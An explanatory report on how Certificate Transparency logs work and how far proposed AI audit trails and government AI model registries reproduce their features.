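# Transparency logs as a model for AI audit trails and registries

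## How Certificate Transparency works, and seven features to check AI proposals for

A transparency log is a record that anyone entitled to read it can check for deleted or altered entries. The check relies on short mathematical proofs, so readers don't have to trust whoever keeps the record. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs in which the organisations that vouch for websites record the certificates they issue, so that wrongly issued ones can be detected. CT began at Google in 2013, and by April 2025 its logs had recorded more than 17 billion certificates, according to Cloudflare (2025), an internet company that runs some of the logs.

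Since 2020, researchers, standards authors and policymakers have proposed that AI developers keep records that outsiders can check. Some want audit trails, which are chronological records of the steps and decisions in making or running a system. Others want registries, which are lists of models, systems or evaluations with information that developers are required to enter. Some of these proposals borrow from CT, whose design isn't limited to websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes a general mechanism that could log any binary data, given some rule about what the log accepts. Operators already run such logs for signed software and some AI models, and the SCITT standard applies the approach to signed statements. The data structure is only part of why CT works, and the other parts are harder to copy.

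### A false certificate that looks genuine

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The signer is a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browser makers have agreed to trust. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check, so the browser can establish that a trusted CA signed the file. Any CA on the browser's list can sign a certificate for any site, which Cloudflare compares to a castle with 150 doors, and the signature doesn't show whether the CA should have signed.

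The 2011 breach of the Dutch CA DigiNotar produced 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names, according to the final tally in IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Traces of the intrusion went back to 17 June. According to the *Interim Report* by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach, DigiNotar itself detected 128 rogue certificates on 19 July and 129 more a day later, and revoked a further 75 on 27 July, 332 in all. But a certificate covering Google's subdomains was still valid on 28 August, when somebody posted its contents publicly. Fox-IT found that attackers had used it for weeks to place themselves between Google and roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

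*Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, mentions that an independent auditor checked DigiNotar every year against a European standard for CAs. DigiNotar also had logs, but someone had deleted parts of them. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, the company therefore did not know which certificates it had issued. Google, whose name was on the worst of the fraudulent certificates, had no list of issued certificates to consult. It caught the fraud through pinning, in which software carries a built-in list of the keys it should accept for particular sites. Pinning works for a few large sites but, as Cloudflare notes, scales badly to the rest of the web.

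The only record of what DigiNotar had signed was on its own servers, where an intruder could edit it. CT has several other organizations keep such records, in a form that makes edits detectable.

### From submission to monitoring

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) set out the protocol in *Certificate Transparency*, published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Version 2.0 formally replaces the 2013 version, but browsers still implement the older one, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, a reference page for web developers.

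When the owner of example.org asks a CA for a certificate, the CA first drafts it, adds a marker that makes browsers reject the draft, signs it, and submits this "precertificate" to several logs. Under the 2013 rules, wrongly issuing a precertificate counts as wrongly issuing a certificate, even if the CA never issues the final one.

Each log then checks that a chain of signatures leads from the submission back to a CA on the log's published list, and it stores the whole chain. This keeps out spam and lets readers attribute every entry to an issuer. The log cannot check whether the applicant controls example.org.

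If the chain is good, the log returns a receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp, which states that the log has recorded the entry or will do so. In the original design, the receipt is only a promise, and the log must record the entry within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. Apple, which like Google keeps a list of logs that its software trusts, caps this delay at 24 hours for logs of the original design and one minute for logs of a newer design. The newer logs hold each submission for a second or two, add the entry, and only then send the receipt, which removes most of the gap between promising to record an entry and recording it.

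The CA puts the receipts into the finished certificate and hands it to the owner of example.org. When a visitor arrives, the browser checks the receipts. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two different logs for a certificate with a lifetime of up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. In both cases, at least two must come from different operators. Chrome already holds the logs' public keys, so it can check the receipts without contacting any log or delaying the connection. If a certificate does not have enough receipts, the check fails and the page does not load.

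Each log adds new entries in batches, usually every few seconds, and signs a short summary of its current state. Monitors, which read logs to look for wrong entries, fetch that summary and every new entry, check that the entries match the summary, and pick out the certificates that interest them. If the owner of example.org learns through a monitor about a certificate she never requested, she can press the CA to revoke it. Browser makers, who also read the logs, can go further and stop trusting the CA.

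### The tree and its proofs

All of this would be of little use if a log operator could drop an embarrassing entry unnoticed. The way the log summarises its contents prevents that.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or record. SHA-256, the hash function in the 2013 standard, turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same 32 bytes, a change of one character gives quite different ones, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. A Merkle tree applies this repeatedly. The log hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains at the top. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

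```
                         root
                 /                  \
            h1234                    h5678
           /     \                  /     \
        h12       h34            h56       h78
       /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
      h1   h2   h3   h4        h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together, and so on upwards. (The log puts a zero byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a one byte in front of a joined pair, so that nobody can pass off an intermediate value as an entry.) Any change to entry 3 changes h3, which changes h34, h1234 and the root. The root therefore fixes every entry beneath it, and the operator signs the root.

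An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. Suppose a reader holds entry 3 of an eight-entry log and the signed root. The operator sends her the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. She hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, then with h12 to get h1234, and then with h5678 to get a root. If her root equals the signed one, entry 3 is in the tree. She doesn't need to see the other seven entries. To fake a proof for a missing entry, the operator would have to find three hashes that lead from that entry to the signed root, which amounts to breaking SHA-256.

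Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and so one hash to the proof. Eight entries need three hashes and sixteen need four. A log with 2³⁰ entries, a little over a billion, needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log of the same construction for the actions of AI agents and measured proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which is the expected 14 hashes.

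A consistency proof shows that a later state of the log contains the earlier one unchanged. Suppose a monitor saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The old root combined h1234 with h56. The operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor first combines h1234 with h56 and checks the result against the root it saved. Then it combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, combines h1234 with that, and checks the result against the new root. Both checks use the same h1234 and h56. If the operator had altered entry 3 in the meantime, no value of h1234 could pass both checks. The proof has at most one more hash than the tree has levels, so for a billion entries it stays under a kilobyte.

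An ordinary database doesn't offer this. Its operator can change a row, and a reader who queries it later will see nothing unusual. Access controls and backups may make tampering harder for a clerk or an intruder, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

A hash chain does better. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so the last hash depends on the whole history, and anyone who saved an earlier hash can check whether the past has changed. But to connect an old entry to the latest hash, a reader must recompute every link in between. Zhang describes this work as proportional to the number of entries for a chain, and to the logarithm of that number for a tree. For the first of a billion entries, a chain requires about 34 gigabytes of hashes and a tree requires 960 bytes. A chain may still be adequate for a small log that a few auditors read from end to end.

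Chains and trees share a weakness, which Zhang concedes about his own system. Someone with full control of the machine can stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the entire tree, and the new tree will pass every internal check. The log is tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected, only if someone else has saved an earlier root. If a company keeps a Merkle tree on its own servers and publishes nothing, outsiders can't detect changes any better than they could with an ordinary database.

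### Split views, commitments and attestation

Publishing roots does not stop a dishonest operator from keeping two trees, each with a consistent history, and showing one to monitors and the other to a chosen victim. No proof within a single tree exposes this, which is called a split view, so readers have to compare the signed roots they have received. The CT literature calls this practice gossip. Two conflicting signed roots for the same log are conclusive evidence of a split view, since the operator cannot deny its own signature.

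The two versions of the standard differ on how far logs must be trusted. In 2013 Laurie and his co-authors expected clients to gossip and Merkle trees to spare everyone from trusting logs blindly. Version 2.0 leaves gossip undefined, pending further research, and concludes that each log remains a trusted third party. In practice, browser makers fill part of the gap. Google tests whether logs are "append-only and consistent from every point of view" (*Certificate Transparency Log Policy*), and Acer's *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (2025) describes software that checks inclusion and tree consistency close to real time.

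An operator can also cheat without a second tree by signing a receipt and never adding the entry. A browser could catch this by asking the log for an inclusion proof, but the log's operator would then learn which sites the user visits. Google's *Opt-in SCT Auditing* rejects direct queries for that reason. Any system that copies CT will face the same conflict between checking and privacy wherever a query about an entry reveals something about the person asking.

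Some records cannot go into a public log as they stand because they contain secrets. Their author can instead publish a commitment, which is a hash of the statement joined to a long random value called a salt. Without the salt, anyone could hash a few likely statements, such as "the model passed" or "the model failed", and see which one matches. The author can later reveal the statement and the salt, and anyone can confirm that they produce the published hash. The commitment fixes what she said and when, but the statement could still be false, and she can keep it secret forever unless a rule requires her to reveal it.

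Attestation lets a reader check which software is running on a machine she cannot inspect. Secure hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs that hash with a key built into the chip. The reader then compares the signed hash with the hash of the program she expects. Zhang names attestation as the missing defence against an owner who rebuilds his own log, provided that someone outside also holds the roots. The reader must trust the chip's maker and the hardware's resistance to attack. Attestation also doesn't show whether the program has bugs or does something she would object to.

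### True entries and missing entries

A log preserves whatever people submit, whether or not it is true. The false Google certificate carried a genuine DigiNotar signature, so a CT log would have accepted it. Both versions of the standard state that logs do not detect wrongly issued certificates and depend on interested parties to notice them.

Interested parties sometimes fail to check the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a CA called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service that Cloudflare runs, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the company learned of them from outsiders, through its vulnerability reporting programme and a CT mailing list, and has no evidence of abuse. Public logs had correctly listed the certificates for months. According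 to ICTbusiness' *Croatian Agency Created Havoc in DNS Services*, a trade-press account, Cloudflare admitted that its monitoring did not catch certificates for an internet address with no domain name. Cloudflare runs both logs and a monitor, so a lack of expertise does not explain the lapse.

Omission is the deeper problem, because a log's cryptography cannot reveal an entry the log never received. If a CA issues a certificate without submitting it to any log, every log remains internally consistent and every proof still verifies.

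Browsers, rather than the logs, enforce CT. Suppose an attacker breaks into a CA to impersonate Google. If he doesn't log his certificate, Chrome rejects it and the attack fails against Chrome's users. If he logs it, Google's monitors can read it after at most twice the merge delay by version 2.0's calculation, or two days under the 24-hour cap. The same rule gives honest site owners a reason to choose a CA that logs everything, because a site whose certificate lacks receipts loses visitors within minutes. Nobody has to search for unlogged certificates, because they don't work in Chrome, and Google doesn't even treat issuing one as a violation of its rules.

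Browser makers took years to require logging. Chrome first required it for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, and for certificates from one CA, Symantec. It extended the requirement to all publicly trusted CAs for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*. Apple's devices enforce a similar rule, and *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (Wilson, 2021) warned CAs that connections would fail if certificates lacked enough receipts. Firefox followed later, with desktop version 135. Enforcement covers only publicly trusted CAs, not the private ones that companies run for internal use. Administrators can switch it off in some settings, and Chrome stops enforcing it after 70 days without a fresh list of logs.

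### Seven features

Each part of CT prevents a particular failure, and a proposal that omits the part allows that failure again. Earlier passages covered how provable history, the receipt, the browser's refusal and the interested monitor do this. The other three parts need some argument.

The first feature is independence. Hardenize, a web security company, observes that a receipt is only a signature, which a log could produce without publishing anything, so a CA and two log operators could together pass off a secret certificate. A CA that ran a log itself would need fewer partners, and some CAs do run logs. The list Apple announced includes logs from two CAs, Sectigo and TrustAsia. Google requires log operators to be independent of one another, but its policy does not require them to be independent of CAs. The rule that receipts must come from two operators protects users, because a CA cannot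 supply all the receipts alone. Until 2022, Chrome instead required one receipt from a Google log. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) replaced that requirement with the present rule.

Having several operators also gives CT spare logs when one fails, and it has needed them. According to Cloudflare, which runs logs, a single bit flipped by faulty hardware or a cosmic ray can make a log produce wrong results and lose its place on the browsers' lists. Cloudflare's own logs had a long outage in November 2023 when a data centre lost power. In 2020 Apple retired a log run by the CA DigiCert because the log's signing key may have been compromised. Certificates with receipts from that log could keep working if they also had one from a log in good standing. Running a log to this standard is expensive, and as of April 2025 only six organisations did it. Anyone who proposes independent logs for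 AI records has to say who would run them and who would pay.

The next feature is public reading. The 2013 standard forbids operators to put any conditions on retrieving or sharing entries. This lets a site owner, rival, journalist or browser maker become a monitor without asking permission. It also makes split views risky, because the operator cannot know who will compare notes. Public reading can do harm even with certificates, and "Certificate Transparency Version 2.0" warns that malicious readers can discover the names of servers that their owners would rather not advertise. Records of AI development may contain trade secrets or instructions for causing harm, so publishing them will often do much more harm, and restricted access or salted commitments may be the most openness a designer can offer.

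Finally, CT's record is narrow. Every entry is a certificate with its chain of signatures, in one fixed format. A monitor's software can search billions of entries for a single name, and the site owner knows whether they requested each certificate it finds. By contrast, an entry that reads "we assessed the risks and found them acceptable" may be true and even useful, but no program can compare it with other entries, and no reader can tell from it alone whether it is wrong.

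| Feature | How CT supplies it | A proposal has it if |
|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | Merkle tree with signed roots and consistency proofs | an outsider who kept an old root can check that the current record extends it |
| Public reading | No conditions on retrieving or sharing entries | anyone can read the entries, and not only a regulator or a customer |
| Operators independent of the party being recorded | Receipts from at least two operators | the developer cannot satisfy the scheme with logs it controls |
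| A receipt on submission | Signed certificate timestamp | the submitter gets signed evidence that a third party can check |
| Someone who refuses what is not logged | Browsers reject certificates without receipts | some party blocks a release, result or action that lacks a receipt |
| Monitors with a reason to look | Site owners searching for their own names | some reader would suffer from a wrong entry and could recognise one |
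| A narrow standard record | One certificate format, with the issuer's chain | software can read every entry and compare any two |

A developer can get provable history and the receipt from existing software. The other five features depend on what people agree to do, and refusal also requires someone with the power to enforce it. In CT, a handful of browser makers have that power and use it at their own discretion. Google, for example, reserves the right to drop any log at any time and for any reason. A proposal can reasonably omit some features. An internal audit trail meant to help engineers trace faults has little need for public monitors. A missing feature matters when a proposal is presented as giving the kind of assurance that CT gives.

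### Four status labels

Four labels describe how far a proposal has progressed, which is separate from how closely it resembles CT. An *idea* is described in a paper or policy document, but there is nothing yet that anyone could run or formally adopt. A *prototype or individual draft* is working code, or a specification that its authors have submitted to a standards body under their own names, without the body's endorsement. An *adopted standard or law* has the approval of a standards body or legislature. Rules still in draft also get this label, but only with the word "draft" attached. *Developer practice* is what companies now do voluntarily and can stop doing.

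When parts of a scheme are at different stages, each part gets its own label, because a document's label can mislead readers about how binding it is. Both CT standards are categorized as "Experimental" and are outside the IETF's standards track, although the IETF reviewed and approved them. They bind CAs in practice because Google and Apple wrote the requirement into their own software, without needing a law or a full internet standard.

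## Audit trails of AI development

Certificate Transparency lets outsiders check one narrow claim, that a CA has disclosed a given certificate. AI developers make much broader claims about their products. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., April 2020) examines how people outside a company could check those claims and makes ten recommendations, one of them about audit trails. Its 59 authors came from OpenAI, Google, Intel and a range of universities and institutes, and included Ben Laurie, a co-author of the CT standard.

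### Verifiable claims

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true people can judge from evidence and arguments. This is looser than formal verification in engineering, which seeks a mathematical proof. Some of the paper's examples of claims that developers might make are much easier to check than others. A log could help test "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", provided the protocols are specific, but no log could settle whether a company acts in line with society's interests, which is another of the examples. The paper acknowledges that many claims about AI development are too vague for anyone to assess from public information.

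An assurance case, a method from safety engineering, can connect evidence to claims about AI development. It is a documented argument that, for example, a nuclear power plant is safe, and it consists of a claim, the evidence, and the reasoning that links them. An audit trail can supply the evidence. If a company claims that it tested a model for bias before release, the trail would need a test entry and a later release entry, both naming the same version of the model. A reader can then check that the versions and dates agree, but still has to find out whether the entries are genuine.

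### Flight recorders and safety standards

According to Brundage and colleagues, AI systems lack traceable logs of how people defined the problem to be solved, then designed, built and ran the system, so nobody is accountable for later claims about it. An audit trail could cover everything from the first decision about a system's purpose to the investigation of an accident. Developers can already produce much of the material for one, including records of code changes, training runs and model outputs.

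Audit trails for AI development have two precedents in other industries. Commercial aircraft carry flight data recorders, which capture several kinds of data every second. Many industries, including nuclear power, require IEC 61508, a basic standard for the safety of control systems that specifies in detail which records a developer must be able to show. These records link each safety requirement to a part of the design, and each part of the design to a test, so readers can see when a requirement has no test. A standard that fixes in advance what a trail must contain gives readers some protection against omissions, which cryptography alone does not.

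The flight recorder is a weaker analogy because it records measurements automatically. Much of an audit trail of AI development would consist of people writing down what they decided and why, as in the minutes of a meeting.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommends that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI, and publish the results free of charge. It says designers must weigh efficiency, completeness, tamperproofing and other considerations in choosing which trails to require. Its discussion of audit trails does not explain how to achieve tamperproofing, or who would need protection from whom, but it does cite one project that had a technical answer, DeepMind's Verifiable Data Audit.

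### Verifiable Data Audit

DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in 2014, handled patient records for NHS hospitals through a unit called DeepMind Health. In March 2017, Ben Laurie and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman announced a new kind of log for that work. *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017) describes a ledger in which every use of a patient's data would add an entry giving the reason. An entry might state that software had checked a blood test against the NHS algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury.

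The ledger would be a Merkle tree, so nobody could alter an old entry without detection. Authorised hospital staff would use an online interface to search the ledger, check it in real time, and set alarms for unusual uses. DeepMind might later let hospitals extend access to patients or patient groups.

The announcement explains the idea by comparison with blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, and does not mention CT. It argues that the health service doesn't need a blockchain. Blockchains use enormous computing effort so that a wide set of participants can agree on a ledger's contents, while the health service already has hospitals and national bodies that people trust to verify it. But the planned software was Trillian, Google's open-source system for verifiable logs, which generalises the design of CT's logs. The hospitals would also have been good monitors, because they are responsible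 for their patients' data and know which uses they have approved.

The post opens with the idea of assurance "without possibility of falsification or omission", but the tree addresses only falsification. To rule out omission, DeepMind would have had to prove that no software in the data centre could read patient data without writing to the ledger. Suleyman and Laurie expected this to take mathematical proofs about the software as well as expert audits of the code and the data centres. CT avoids the problem because browsers reject unlogged certificates, whereas an unlogged read of a patient's record works just as well as a logged one.

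DeepMind appears never to have announced a working version. In its reply to a panel of independent reviewers it had appointed, DeepMind (2017) promised three first steps within the year: logging all access to stored patient data by people and machines, starting to reduce the manual code audits needed to show that the logging was complete, and giving hospitals reports on request. None of these steps involves a ledger that hospitals could verify for themselves.

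According to the hospital trust Royal Free London, it was announced in November 2018 that Streams, the hospital app at the centre of this work, would move with its team to Google Health UK. Google then reportedly disbanded the reviewers' panel, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. In August 2021, Google announced the closure of its health division, according to a timeline by the campaign group medConfidential. Nothing had obliged DeepMind to finish the ledger or Google to keep the panel. Brundage and colleagues still called Verifiable Data Audit a proposed project when they cited it in 2020, three years after its announcement.

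### Trails for independent auditors

The 2020 recommendation had produced little by the end of the following year. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), an update published in *Science*, reported that nobody had yet created standards and logging mechanisms that covered the range of AI applications, though some work was under way for particular fields such as automated vehicles. The paper also said that an audit builds trust only if people trust the auditor and if failing it has consequences. The same conditions apply to any log.

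*Governing AI safety through independent audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposes regular audits by outside firms, modelled on financial auditing, for life-critical systems such as self-driving cars and medical devices. The auditors would turn laws and guidelines into rules that a system either meets or fails. The scheme's three principles are that developers assess risks before a system goes into use, an audit trail records how the system operates, and auditors check that it follows the rules of its jurisdiction and industry.

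The trail in this scheme closely resembles a flight recorder. It covers the system in operation and includes little about how the company developed it. For a medical device, it would hold sensor data and a time-stamped record of every keypress, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure or near miss. Falco and colleagues stress that an investigation also needs witnesses, physical evidence and an agency that people trust. They would like companies to be required to publish anonymised incident data, which goes further than American aviation, where only approved aggregate analyses become public.

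The paper names three possible enforcers: insurers, courts and government agencies. An insurer could decline to cover a company that has no continuous log. It also needs the log itself, to work out who was at fault after an accident. In the paper's example, a self-driving car's sensors go out of alignment after a garage repairs a flat tyre. Without a record of everyone who worked on the car, nobody can say whether the manufacturer or the garage should pay. Like CT, this arrangement has a party that can refuse when there is no log and a reader with money at stake, both of which Verifiable Data Audit partly lacked. But it doesn't protect against a company that edits its recorder before the auditor arrives. The paper discusses what the trail should contain and who should demand it, but not how to detect changes to it.

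### A full design for language models

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design that treats tampering as a central problem. The audit trail must be tamper-evident and must link technical events to the human decisions about them. The design is intended for companies that build products on language models, and is intended to fit rules such as the EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems.

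One of the paper's two scenarios involves an imaginary bank whose chatbot advises customers on mortgages. A customer follows its advice and later learns that the product was unsuitable. The bank then wants to know which version of the model was live that day, what instructions it had, and who had approved it. According to the paper, many companies have this information scattered over experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The proposed audit trail would collect it under shared identifiers for each model, dataset and deployment.

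| Stage | What the trail records about the system | What it records about decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (only for companies that train the base model) | Source and licence of each part of the training data, filtering steps, dataset versions, training settings, evaluations behind the release | Approval to start a large training run, exceptions for particular data, terms of release |
| Model selection | Exact model and version, where the company got it, licence limits, the provider's documentation | Intended and excluded uses, risk flags, the responsible owner, permission to proceed |
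| Adaptation and evaluation | Data and runs for further training, human feedback, versions of prompts and safety rules, test results and their scope | Who authorised release, for what use, with which conditions or waivers |
| Deployment | Which approved version went live, when and where, and with what settings, tools and filters | Who may change the system or roll it back, the go-live decision, limits such as a pilot group |
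| Monitoring and incident response | Usage data, recurring checks, changes in behaviour, triggered filters, reported problems | Who assessed a problem, on what evidence, what they did about it, what follow-up they owe |

The right-hand column distinguishes this design from ordinary engineering logs. Experiment-tracking tools already store settings and test scores, but they often don't record who waived a safety check or why.

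The architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code inside existing tools create entries for events such as the end of a training run or a change of settings. People add their decisions at fixed checkpoints, as approvals, risk waivers or attestations. An attestation here is a person's statement, for instance that testing is complete, not a proof produced by secure hardware. The store layer keeps all the entries in one sequence. In the use layer, auditors verify the sequence, filter it by model or date, compare versions and export evidence. Viewing or exporting the evidence can itself create an entry.

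Every entry has the same few fields: an identifier, a time, the system and person responsible, the type of event, and the relevant model, dataset and deployment. A free-form field holds the details. An industry could add a profile with stricter rules. One suggested rule requires an approval before any completed deployment. Software could then flag a deployment with no approval, just as an IEC 61508 auditor can notice a requirement without a test.

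### The hash chain and the library

Tamper evidence comes from a hash chain:

```
hash 1 = SHA-256(entry 1 + "GENESIS")
hash 2 = SHA-256(entry 2 + hash 1)
hash 3 = SHA-256(entry 3 + hash 2)
```

Suppose entry 1 is a failed safety test, entry 2 an approval and entry 3 a deployment. If somebody only changes "failed" to "passed" in entry 1, the entry no longer matches its stored hash, and the verifier reports the first mismatch. But, as with a Merkle tree on a company's own servers, the same person can recompute all three hashes, and the new chain passes. They can also delete entry 3, since the first two entries still form a valid chain.

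Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain lets auditors confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. This works only if the auditor already has a later hash from another source, or if the company cannot rewrite its own storage. They also list stronger options: digital signatures for each person or organisation that writes to the trail, storage that cannot be overwritten, links to outside timestamping or transparency services, and a ledger run by a neutral party.

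The paper's open-source Python library, llm-audit-trail, implements the basic chain. One component plugs into Hugging Face's widely used training software and writes entries when training starts, reaches checkpoints and ends. Other components register datasets and record requests to a live model. A command-line tool lets risk staff approve, waive or attest without touching the code. The log is a plain text file with one entry per line, and a verifier replays it. For live requests, the library stores hashes of the question and the answer, the response time and an optional short preview. The paper does not describe salting these hashes, so someone who obtained the log could test guesses about short or predictable questions.

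The paper describes the overhead as modest but reports no measurements. It bases the claim on how little code a team has to change, which is evidence about the work of installing the library but not about its overhead once it is running. Storage looks manageable. The paper's sample entry takes up roughly half a kilobyte, so a service that handles a million requests a day and logs each request and response as separate entries would add about a gigabyte daily. Speed is more doubtful because each entry needs the hash of the one before it, so servers writing to a single chain have to take turns. The paper leaves coordination among many writers to future work, along with any study of whether auditors find the trail useful.

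A chain also makes it awkward to show an outsider part of the record. If the bank exports only the entries about its mortgage chatbot, the links between hashes break, and to restore them it would have to hand over everything in between, including entries about unrelated products. A Merkle tree avoids this problem because each exported entry can come with its own inclusion proof.

A hash chain can preserve uninformative entries. The sample log, for example, registers a public dataset of film reviews with the version "latest" and the licence "unknown". The log is only a demonstration, and the library has an optional field for a hash of the dataset, which would identify the exact version. But a company could fill a real audit trail with entries like this one, and the trail would still pass every hash check.

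### Scores and status

| Feature | 2020 report | Verifiable Data Audit, as announced | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | No mechanism | Planned, with a Merkle tree | Partly: an auditor with an old hash and the whole log can check |
| Public reading | No | No, hospitals only at first | No, authorised auditors |
| Operators independent of the party being recorded | No | No, DeepMind would run it | Only as an option |
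| A receipt on submission | No | None described | No, though writers can sign entries |
| Someone who refuses what is not logged | No | No | No, though a profile could flag a missing approval |
| Monitors with a reason to look | Partly: auditors and regulators | Yes, the hospitals | Partly: mostly the company's own risk staff |
| A narrow standard record | No, asks standards bodies to write one | Partly: the time, nature and purpose of each use | Partly: common fields with free-form details |

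Verifiable Data Audit and the 2020 report's audit trail recommendation are both ideas. The 2026 paper's library is a prototype, but its neutral ledger, industry profiles and exchange of evidence between companies are still ideas.

Low scores matter less for some uses than for others. The bank in the 2026 paper is investigating itself and wants the right answer, so a trail on its own servers works well, and the chain guards against careless edits or a junior employee covering up a mistake. If the customer sues, the same trail is much weaker evidence, because the bank controls it and has a reason to want a particular answer.

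### When the company runs its own log

A company that both keeps the audit trail and operates the log can do more than rewrite old entries. The times in the log come from the company's own clocks, so it could write a year of tidy entries the week before an audit. It could also keep two trails, one for the regulator and one for a large customer. Signatures can show which employee signed an entry and make it harder for one department to forge another's, but they don't help much against the company itself, which controls its employees' keys. An auditor who sees the log only on request sees whatever version exists on that day.

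An outsider can prevent much of this by storing the log's latest hash, which is 64 characters long and reveals practically nothing about the entries. If the company sends the hash every evening to a customer, a regulator or an insurer of the kind Falco and colleagues describe, it risks being found out later if it changes anything older than a day or backdates a year of entries. Two recipients who compare their hashes would also expose a split view. The recipient has to keep the hashes and must at some point have the right to check the log against them. Ojewale and colleagues treat outside anchoring as an extra for companies that want stronger integrity, but it belongs in the minimum design of any trail that outsiders are supposed to rely on.

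Daily hashes neither prevent nor reveal omissions. A team can remove the logging code from a training script, or make the real decision in a meeting and record a different reason. The 2026 paper suggests that a company unwilling to share its log could publish signed references to particular entries, together with hashes of the model files. Although the paper doesn't propose this use, customers could check those references for one important omission, a model that was never logged. A bank could refuse to install any vendor's model whose hash doesn't appear in such a reference. This would give the vendor the same reason to log a model that Chrome gives a CA to log a certificate. The check works only for customers who receive the model file. A customer who uses the model over the internet can't compute its hash, and would need the vendor's hardware to attest to what it is running.

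## Government registries of AI models

A bank may choose not to use an unlogged model, but other banks can still install it. Some researchers propose a government registry in which developers would have to describe their most powerful models. It would be illegal for anyone to use such a model until its developer had registered it.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) made an early call for a government registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They objected that only the companies building such models knew what they were building or how they tested it. (Hadfield, a law and technology scholar, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018.) Under their plan, anyone developing a model slightly more capable than GPT-4 would confidentially tell a secure government office its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities.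 The developer would keep the model and the data files. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive information would at a minimum lose its registration. Because deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, it would then lose every lawful customer at once.

Hadfield and three co-authors then worked out the details in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), in consultation with Cuéllar and O'Reilly.

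### What developers would enter, and when

McKernon and colleagues suggest that a developer should register a model that meets any one of four conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing.
- Its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model processes.
- It has at least 10¹² active parameters, meaning adjustable internal values that it uses on a typical input.
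- Its training took at least 10²³ operations, and it either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject or has shown that it makes such a subject easier to enter. The subjects are nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, cyberattacks, and AI that copies or improves itself.

McKernon and colleagues chose these example values to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation. Their report cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, two years after publication a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with between a sixth and an eighth of the operations, and the new model would not meet the first condition. McKernon and colleagues accept that governments would have to keep adjusting the thresholds.

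Developers would register a model before public deployment, when they have finished most of their tests and can describe it accurately. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm earlier, for instance if developers lose control of it in testing. The registry would have no entry for such a model. The risk of harm before deployment has become harder to ignore. According to Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, California has sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

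After release, the developer would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought that the quarterly reports then under discussion in the United States were too burdensome and that yearly ones were too slow. Similarly, signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office a report when they release a model and generally update it at least every six months for their most capable models, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

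Related models could share one entry as a family. A new version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the family's most capable version by, say, 20 per cent in size, computing power or training data. If each new version became the baseline for the next, five successive increases of 15 per cent would double the computing power without requiring a full submission, and the office might learn of this only at the next half-yearly update.

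| Subject | What the developer enters | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and average active parameters | |
| Computing power | All operations used in training and later adjustment, to within 10% of an independent assessment | |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data chosen from a list | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, numbers and kinds of layers, notable departures from standard designs | Precise configurations |
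| Hardware | Total capacity of the computing clusters, and any cloud provider | Locations and detailed inventories |
| Security | Measures protecting the model, its code and its data | |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of the tests it ran | Any test it did not run |
| Use and monitoring | Main purposes, other known uses, warning thresholds and planned responses | |

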